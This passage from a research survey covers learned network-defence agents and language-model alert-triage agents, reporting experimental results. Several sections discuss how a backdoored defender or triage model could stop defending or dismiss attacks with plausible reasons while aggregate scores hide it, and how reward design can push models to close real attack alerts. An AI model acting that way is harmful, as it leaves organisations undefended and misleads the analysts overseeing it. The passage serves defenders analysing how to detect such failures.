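| People | not tested | −2,956 | not tested | −2,875 |

Only the learned agent trained with noise did better overall than the simple rule, though Nyberg and colleagues make this claim for their learned agents in general. The version trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule in every setting, and also worse than doing nothing.

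That version was usually the best at stopping the attacker, but it disabled far too much of the network. Against the Guided attacker with users present, it lost 1,435 points to break-ins and 11,770 to its own actions. The penalty for its actions was as large as that for keeping about ten machines with the highest availability rating switched off for the full two hours (240 steps). The human operators lost 815 points to their own actions, less than the penalty for one such machine. The operators let the attacker do somewhat more damage, but they were much better at ignoring false alarms.

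Training with noise made the agent more cautious. It waited 94% of the time, compared with 85% for the other version. The real false-alert rate with users present was over three times the rate used in training, so training with more realistic noise might improve the agent further.

Against the Guided attacker, even the human defenders did slightly worse on average than a defender that did nothing, and only one of the three did better. This reflects the scoring more than their skill, since few owners would accept an intruder on the payroll server. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that the penalty for break-ins would have to be roughly 30% higher before any agent was worth using against this attacker. The published averages suggest that an increase of about 25% would be enough for the noise-trained agent when there are no users. With users, the penalty would have to be about 3.4 times as large.

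The noise-trained agent was more useful against the Exploratory attacker, but its results varied widely because it sometimes let Lore reach the staff computers. With users present, it beat doing nothing by 2,278 points, with a standard deviation of 4,745. Each agent ran for about 30 episodes. If these were spread evenly over the four settings, the average is uncertain by about 1,700 points, so the advantage in that setting could be due to chance. The human result, about three times better, comes from only two people.

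Nyberg and colleagues removed up to three machines in some episodes, and no agent's score changed significantly. None of the three was a target of the Guided attacker, so this was a fairly easy test of adapting to a new network.

### Faults that a simulator would hide

For several rounds, Lore wasn't working properly, and the researchers credited the agents with stopping it. They noticed the problem only when the defender that does nothing also did very well. After that, they began each day by running Lore against the undefended network to check that its attacks succeeded.

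The simulated staff could originally switch machines on, so they undid the agent's shutdowns. Nyberg and colleagues also had to drop an action that deleted user accounts, because Lore mostly took over the main administrator's account, and deleting that account broke the machine.

Another mistake, which lasted throughout the evaluation, was that the log server where Lore started had no monitoring software, so the agents could neither see the server nor disable it. A defender on the range could therefore never shut the attacker out completely, as it could in the training simulator, and Lore kept causing alerts by scanning the network from that server.

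Such faults would complicate an investigation into a suspected backdoor. If an agent doesn't stop an attack, the cause could be a hidden trigger, a missing entry in the translation table or a command stuck in a queue. An investigator would need records from every step between the log entry and the machine, because the agent's own record can show that a machine was isolated when it wasn't.

### Training on the emulated network

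Du and Kiekintveld train their agent, FOE-Dreamer, on the emulated network that it will defend, so they don't need a separate simulator. They call this an "operational network", meaning an emulated network with real software on a real cloud platform, not one that an organisation uses for its work. Both the attackers and the users are scripts.

The network has eight Linux machines, including two public web servers, a database and three staff workstations. Every five seconds the agent receives alert counts and other signs from each machine. It can isolate or reboot a machine, increase its logging, set a decoy or do nothing. Rebooting takes two to six seconds and isolation takes less than one second, so the agent learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equivalent.

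Since each real step takes five seconds, the agent does most of its learning in a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Training repeats four stages:

1. Run the current agent in eight copies of the network and record what happens.
2. Train the world model to predict the recorded observations and rewards.
3. Let the agent practise on sequences that the world model generates.
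4. Improve the policy using the results of that practice.

The world model separates the effects of the agent's actions from ordinary users' activity. Another part of the system infers the attacker's behaviour from recent observations, because the two scripted attackers respond differently to decoys. "Avoidant" leaves a machine as soon as it suspects a decoy, while "Enticed" may continue if the target is valuable.

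Du and Kiekintveld trained each method for three days from five random starting points. Rainbow and IQN are standard algorithms that learn without a world model. The expert rule places decoys and isolates any machine that raises a serious alarm. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Defender | Avoidant | Enticed |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model only | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
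| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Expert rule | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| Does nothing | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow, but it had more information during training. The test network supplied labels for the attacker's next action and the machine it targeted. The finished agent doesn't need these labels, but the part that predicts the attacker learned from them, and Du and Kiekintveld say they also help separate attackers from users. The version with only a world model had no labels and still beat Rainbow, by 24 points against Avoidant and 18 against Enticed. The rest of the improvement, more than half of the total, came from parts that relied on the labels. The owner of a production network could rarely supply such labels, because they would rarely know what an intruder was about to do.

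Three days in eight copies of the network allow at most about 400,000 steps, a fifth of what Vejde used in its simulator. Even that many steps would include thousands of attacks, and a production network won't have an intruder who attacks on schedule while the agent learns. An untrained agent would also disrupt real work as it tried out actions.

The tests used the same two attackers as training, so they don't show how FOE-Dreamer would handle a new one. Du and Kiekintveld also describe several recurring failures. Against Enticed, the agent sometimes used both its decoys in the first 30 steps and had none left when the attacker moved on. Against Avoidant, it sometimes alternated between isolating and rebooting a machine because it could not determine which attacker it faced. Sudden bursts of user activity also temporarily disrupted the world model.

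Other systems combine emulation with a conventional simulator. Du and Kiekintveld explain that CSLE collects statistics on how an emulated network behaves, uses them to train a defender in simulation, and then tests the defender on the emulated network. CyGIL also combines the two in one training environment and generates its simulator from the emulated network's data. Both methods make training faster, but their simulators can reflect only recorded behaviour.

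### Moving attackers between environments

Attacking agents face the same translation problem. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attackers in the simulator CyberWheel and moved them to other simulators without retraining. They used a handwritten translation to convert observations and actions into common attack stages, such as discovering a machine or exploiting a service. They also tested a learned encoder that made observations from different simulators more similar.

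In NetSecGame, which is fairly similar to CyberWheel, the attacker won 13.5% of games without any translation and 47.4% with the handwritten translation. Adding the encoder lowered this to 45.2%. Saika and colleagues point out that the encoder reduced the difference between the two simulators' win rates by 70%, but this was only because the attacker's win rate in CyberWheel fell from 99.1% to 60.5%.

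In CyberBattleSim, which differs more from CyberWheel, the attacker won none of its games with the handwritten translation alone and all 20 with the encoder. These games used a single network layout, a chain of machines, but they still show that matching the format of an observation isn't enough if the same number means something different in each environment.

The study contains less evidence about emulated networks. Saika and colleagues compared the mix of actions that transferred attackers used with the mix used by an attacker on an emulated network, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. For the attacker from CyberWheel, the divergence was 0.111 before translation and 0.087 after. But two attackers can use scans and exploits in similar proportions and still differ in whether they choose the right machines in the right order. Saika and colleagues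 leave full tests on emulated networks to future work.

### The British defence trials

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence research programme. According to Hicks and colleagues, the programme supported four test environments, from an abstract simulator to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and physical hardware. One aim was to train an agent in PrimAITE, a mid-level simulator, and then move it to PalisAIDE. Hicks and colleagues cite a report that this had some success but took a great deal of engineering work.

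Another of the programme's agents defended a physical test bed made up of sensors, a small robot, servers and laptops. During a staged attack, it blocked connections from machines that contacted the attacker's server, scanned the network or tried to guess passwords. In two of these three cases, it dismissed an alert before blocking the connection. The programme's participants judged all three responses suitable and comparable to those of a human defender.

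Their 2024 account gives only these examples, with no success rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with a simpler defender. It shows that an agent could act on real equipment, but not how reliably. The companies and the government laboratory that ran the programme also wrote the account, so it isn't an independent assessment. Most of the research still took place in simulators, and the largest network that a trained agent had successfully defended had about 20 machines.

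The US defence research agency DARPA runs a similar programme called CASTLE. Vyas describes it as a phased effort to develop learned attackers and defenders in realistic simulated and emulated networks, aimed at eventual deployment.

None of the tests described here took place on a production network. Du and Kiekintveld leave such tests to future work, and Nyberg and colleagues say their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because of false alerts.

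### Requirements for deployment

A systematic review by Vyas, Bolton and colleagues (2025), *Towards the deployment of realistic autonomous cyber network defence*, examined 55 papers and listed requirements for agents and their test environments. It then checked 15 studies of defenders built for custom environments. The table shows how many met some of the main requirements.

| Requirement | Studies that met it |
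|---|---|
| Plans a sequence of responses | 15 of 15 |
| Adapts when machines or subnets change | 9 of 15 |
| Keeps its performance outside simulation | 3 of 15 |
| Trains against an automated attacker | 3 of 15 |
| Can explain its decisions | 2 of 15 |
| Test environment includes attacks on the agent itself, such as backdoors | 0 of 15 |

Vyas and colleagues add that the nine studies in the second row used simulated networks, which don't fully represent changes in a real network. Their review appeared before the 2026 experiments in Sweden and Texas, which give new evidence on performance outside simulation. But neither tested a backdoored agent, and Du and Kiekintveld explicitly exclude poisoned policies from the threats they consider.

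A backdoor test on a range would show whether the trigger still reaches the agent after raw network data is converted into the agent's input. The agent on ADS-24 sees attack steps and types of machine, but no user names or raw log text, so a name like "Alice" could never reach it. An attacker would need a trigger made of attack steps, such as a particular combination of steps on two kinds of server. As on the factory network, false alerts from ordinary users could also activate the backdoor by accident.

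The total score could also hide the backdoor. If a trigger made the noise-trained agent wait throughout a Guided attack with users present, its average score would improve from −5,812 to about −2,883, the score for doing nothing. The agent would lose about 2,883 points to break-ins instead of 1,655, but it would no longer lose the 4,157 points normally deducted for its own actions. A tester would therefore have to report the points lost to break-ins separately to see that the agent had stopped defending the network.

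## Language-model agents on real and replayed alert queues

Learned network defenders have not yet been deployed outside test ranges, but security teams already use language models to triage real alerts. If a model escalates a harmless event, an analyst loses a few minutes, but if it dismisses an attack, nobody may ever look at that attack again. The rate of missed attacks means little without the rate of false alarms, and vice versa, because a model can bring either one to zero by giving every alert the same verdict.

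### 1,247 alerts from one staged attack

In October 2026, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues published a detailed test of such agents, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through Wazuh, the monitoring program that the Swedish cyber range also used. They then sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. The agent started with only the alert and had to decide what to search for.

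They compared five common ways of organising the work, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and answers.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine reviews and revises its own answer.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions, answers them and then revises.

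Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2%. Reviewing an answer usually made it worse. For example, Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong.

Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that found no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, though it may only mean that they had searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

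This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise. But Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attack alerts, and of these they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79 respectively. ReAct seems to have done worse overall mainly because its searches more often found no records.

### How AIDA reaches a verdict

Tsegai and colleagues then built their own system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which divides the work among four components:

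1. The Strategist, a language model, requests up to five searches and then commits to a verdict, citing its evidence.
2. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs each search and adds the result to a permanent record, which distinguishes an empty search from a failed one.
3. The Adversary, another language-model role, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
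4. The Judge, also a language-model role, weighs both sides and either decides or asks for another round, up to a limit of three.

The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of malicious activity, and can dismiss one only with an explanation of why the event is harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, a high share because attacks made up 18.0% of the sample. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, it would escalate about 1.3% of alerts, and about one escalation in 13 would be a real attack. At roughly 11 cents per alert, processing 10,000 alerts a day would cost about $1,100 a day.

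### How much one scenario supports

Two detection rules, both reacting to failed requests to a web server, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless alerts in the sample. A one-line filter that escalated everything from those two rules would therefore have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures. The test mostly measures whether an agent recognises web scanning. AIDA caught one of the five attack alerts from other stages of the attack.

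The experiment also doesn't show that the system catches more attacks because of its four-part design. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist with only the Executor caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and Judge cut false alarms from five to one but made the system use more than five times as much text.

Some of the gain may come from the Strategist's instructions, which include warnings that a lack of matching events doesn't make an alert harmless and that the alert's own text is often the only sign of scanning. Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted these instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack. Giving Direct-Prompt the same warnings would show how much of the improvement comes from the wording.

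They also tested AIDA on a second staged attack, which included password cracking and data theft. It missed one of about 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts in total. That is encouraging, but with so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. The other five approaches were not tested on this attack, so the evidence for AIDA's advantage over them comes from only one scenario, and the 3.1% figure is not a reliable basis for planning a real deployment.

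*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that, on several investigation tasks, models often reported harmless activity as an attack. This is the opposite of the tendency behind the 40.4% figure, which is therefore not a general property of language models.

### Alerts from a working company

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used alerts from a large company's security centre. In this system, a language model drafts a triage guide from 100 past alerts, tests it on them, and revises it after each batch of errors. The system accepts a guide only if it misses none of the attacks among those 100 alerts. If no guide passes, every alert goes to a person.

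They then tested the guides on 150 later alerts of each type, using DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without a guide. The table gives averages over three runs. The shares of harmless alerts closed are calculated from the accuracy and recall they report.

| Alert type | Attacks in test | Caught, no guide | Caught, REFINE | Harmless closed, no guide | Harmless closed, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | 11% | 34% |
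| Suspicious processes | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | 68% | 76% |
| Credential theft | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | 51% | 47% |
| Command and control | 5 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% |

The guide for suspicious processes caught every attack among the older alerts but missed almost a fifth of the attacks among later alerts of the same type from the same company. For credential theft, REFINE caught every attack but left analysts with more than half of the harmless alerts.

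The "attacks" here are alerts that the company's analysts chose to escalate, so these figures measure how often the model agreed with the analysts. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert and the model did the same, the test counted the model's decision as correct.

### Letting the model close alerts

In Canale's simulated infrastructure, a model that triaged every alert removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. A fixed policy reduced the damage by sending the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and letting the model close the rest only at a stated confidence of 0.9 or more. Under this policy, 102 of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated worlds reached an analyst regardless of the model's answers. Gemini 4 kept at least one alert open for each of the other 25, but on three new worlds it closed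 every alert for four of 23 attacks.

Canale also simulated automatic containment based on the model's verdicts. This stopped 17 attacks, after a median of 8.9 minutes, but two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity. Sending every alert to a person was slower, with a median of 28.7 minutes, but stopped 32 attacks.

Training can make a model too willing to close alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack to review, and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. After this training, the model closed 43% to 86% of attack alerts of types it had never seen, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects that the reward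 caused the increase but could not confirm it.

### Time saved and attacks caught

Field studies mostly measure speed. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), a study by Microsoft researchers, compared 89 organisations that had adopted the company's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. The adopters resolved incidents 30% faster than the comparison group in the third month after adoption, but there was no clear difference in the first two months. The tool may not explain the whole gain, because adopters may also have hired staff or changed procedures. Faster resolution also does not mean that incidents were resolved correctly.

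For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues did 14 months of fieldwork in a university's security centre. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and helped build an assistant that searches logs and drafts reports. The assistant can't change anything on the network, and an analyst makes every decision. Over the last months of the study, six analysts used it on 108 real tickets.

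For the three most frequent users, the researchers estimate a time saving of 30% to 50%. They compared recorded times with the analysts' own guesses of how long the work would take manually, and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant. The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of reports but agreed with its verdict on only 67% of tickets. In all seven outright conflicts, the assistant had labelled the event malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the absence of conflicts in the other direction could mean that the assistant missed no attacks or that the analysts missed the same ones.

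The best evidence on that question comes from a randomised trial, although Microsoft ran it on its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 reported emails, with or without the agent. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of that gain came from skipping emails the agent had judged harmless, which the product closes without review.

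The effect on attacks caught was much smaller. With the agent's real verdicts, which were all correct on these emails, the share of malicious emails caught rose from 79% to 88%. Bono also added artificial mistakes to the agent's verdicts, so that it caught 80% of malicious emails and one in five of its malicious verdicts was wrong. With those mistakes, there was no significant difference from working without the agent.

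In those artificial mistakes, the agent dismissed an attack email and gave a plausible reason. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working alone missed 17%. Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having people review what the agent has cleared. But the misled analysts still caught 54% of the attacks, all of which automatic closing would have missed. A backdoored model that wrote a convincing reason for each dismissal would mislead its reviewers in much the same way.

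Security staff are aware of this risk. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. One manager said people skip a review once because the tool has worked well, then skip it "again and again". Most practitioners wanted the model to give advice, not make decisions autonomously. Analysts have so far tended to use models for advice too. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts whose most common requests to GPT-4 were for help with understanding commands and with writing.

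### Why ordinary misses can hide a backdoor

Suppose an intruder's activity raises several alerts and the triage agent dismisses all of them. The owner wants to know whether this was bad luck or a backdoor. If every miss is independent, the chance that a clean agent misses five attack alerts in a row at a 40.4% miss rate is

0.404⁵ ≈ 0.011, or about 1%.

At a 3.1% miss rate, two misses are already less likely than that:

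0.031² ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.

A backdoor is therefore easier to notice in an accurate agent, because the agent makes fewer ordinary errors that could be confused with the backdoor's effects. The chance of a backdoor before any misses were seen also matters, as it does with a scanner's flag. Suppose that chance was one in 1,000, and that the backdoor would make the agent dismiss every alert containing the trigger. The table shows the chance that the agent has a backdoor, given the misses. The last column is for alerts so alike that a clean agent would either catch them all or miss them all.

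| What the owner sees | If misses are independent | If the alerts stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| Five misses, agent that usually misses 40.4% | 8.5% | 0.25% |
| Two misses, agent that usually misses 3.1% | 51% | 3.1% |

Real misses are often closer to the last column, because one intruder tends to produce similar alerts and a model that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next for the same reason. When Canale ran the smaller Gemini model again on the same 169 alerts, it gave every alert the same verdict as before, so repeating an alert added no information.

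AIDA's results show how misleading the simple calculation can be. AIDA missed all three service-scanning alerts in the main test. At its average miss rate of 3.1%, the chance of three independent misses is about one in 33,000, yet nobody had planted a backdoor. AIDA was probably poor at recognising that kind of scan. Web scanning made up nearly all of the attack alerts, so the average doesn't reliably indicate how often AIDA misses service scans.

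A fault outside the model can also cause a run of misses. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. If the log database stopped returning records, an agent like it would dismiss five attack alerts in a row about 93% of the time. The owner would see much the same thing if an intruder had planted text in the logs.

Different agents can also miss the same attacks. All five approaches in the October study missed the same 26 attack alerts. Given their individual miss rates, independent errors would have led all five to miss only about nine of the same alerts. The approaches shared a model, but different models can also make the same errors. On one set of test questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. More accurate models tended to agree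 more. However, the benchmark that found over-suspicious models reported little overlap in their errors. Because these findings differ, an owner has to measure the overlap on their own kind of alerts.

The owner can usefully compare the dismissals with the agent's miss rate on the same kind of attack without the suspected trigger. To measure that rate, the owner can use the control suggested for the "Alice" experiment and rerun the missed alerts with one detail changed and the log searches working. If the agent then escalates nearly all of them, a high overall miss rate no longer explains the dismissals.
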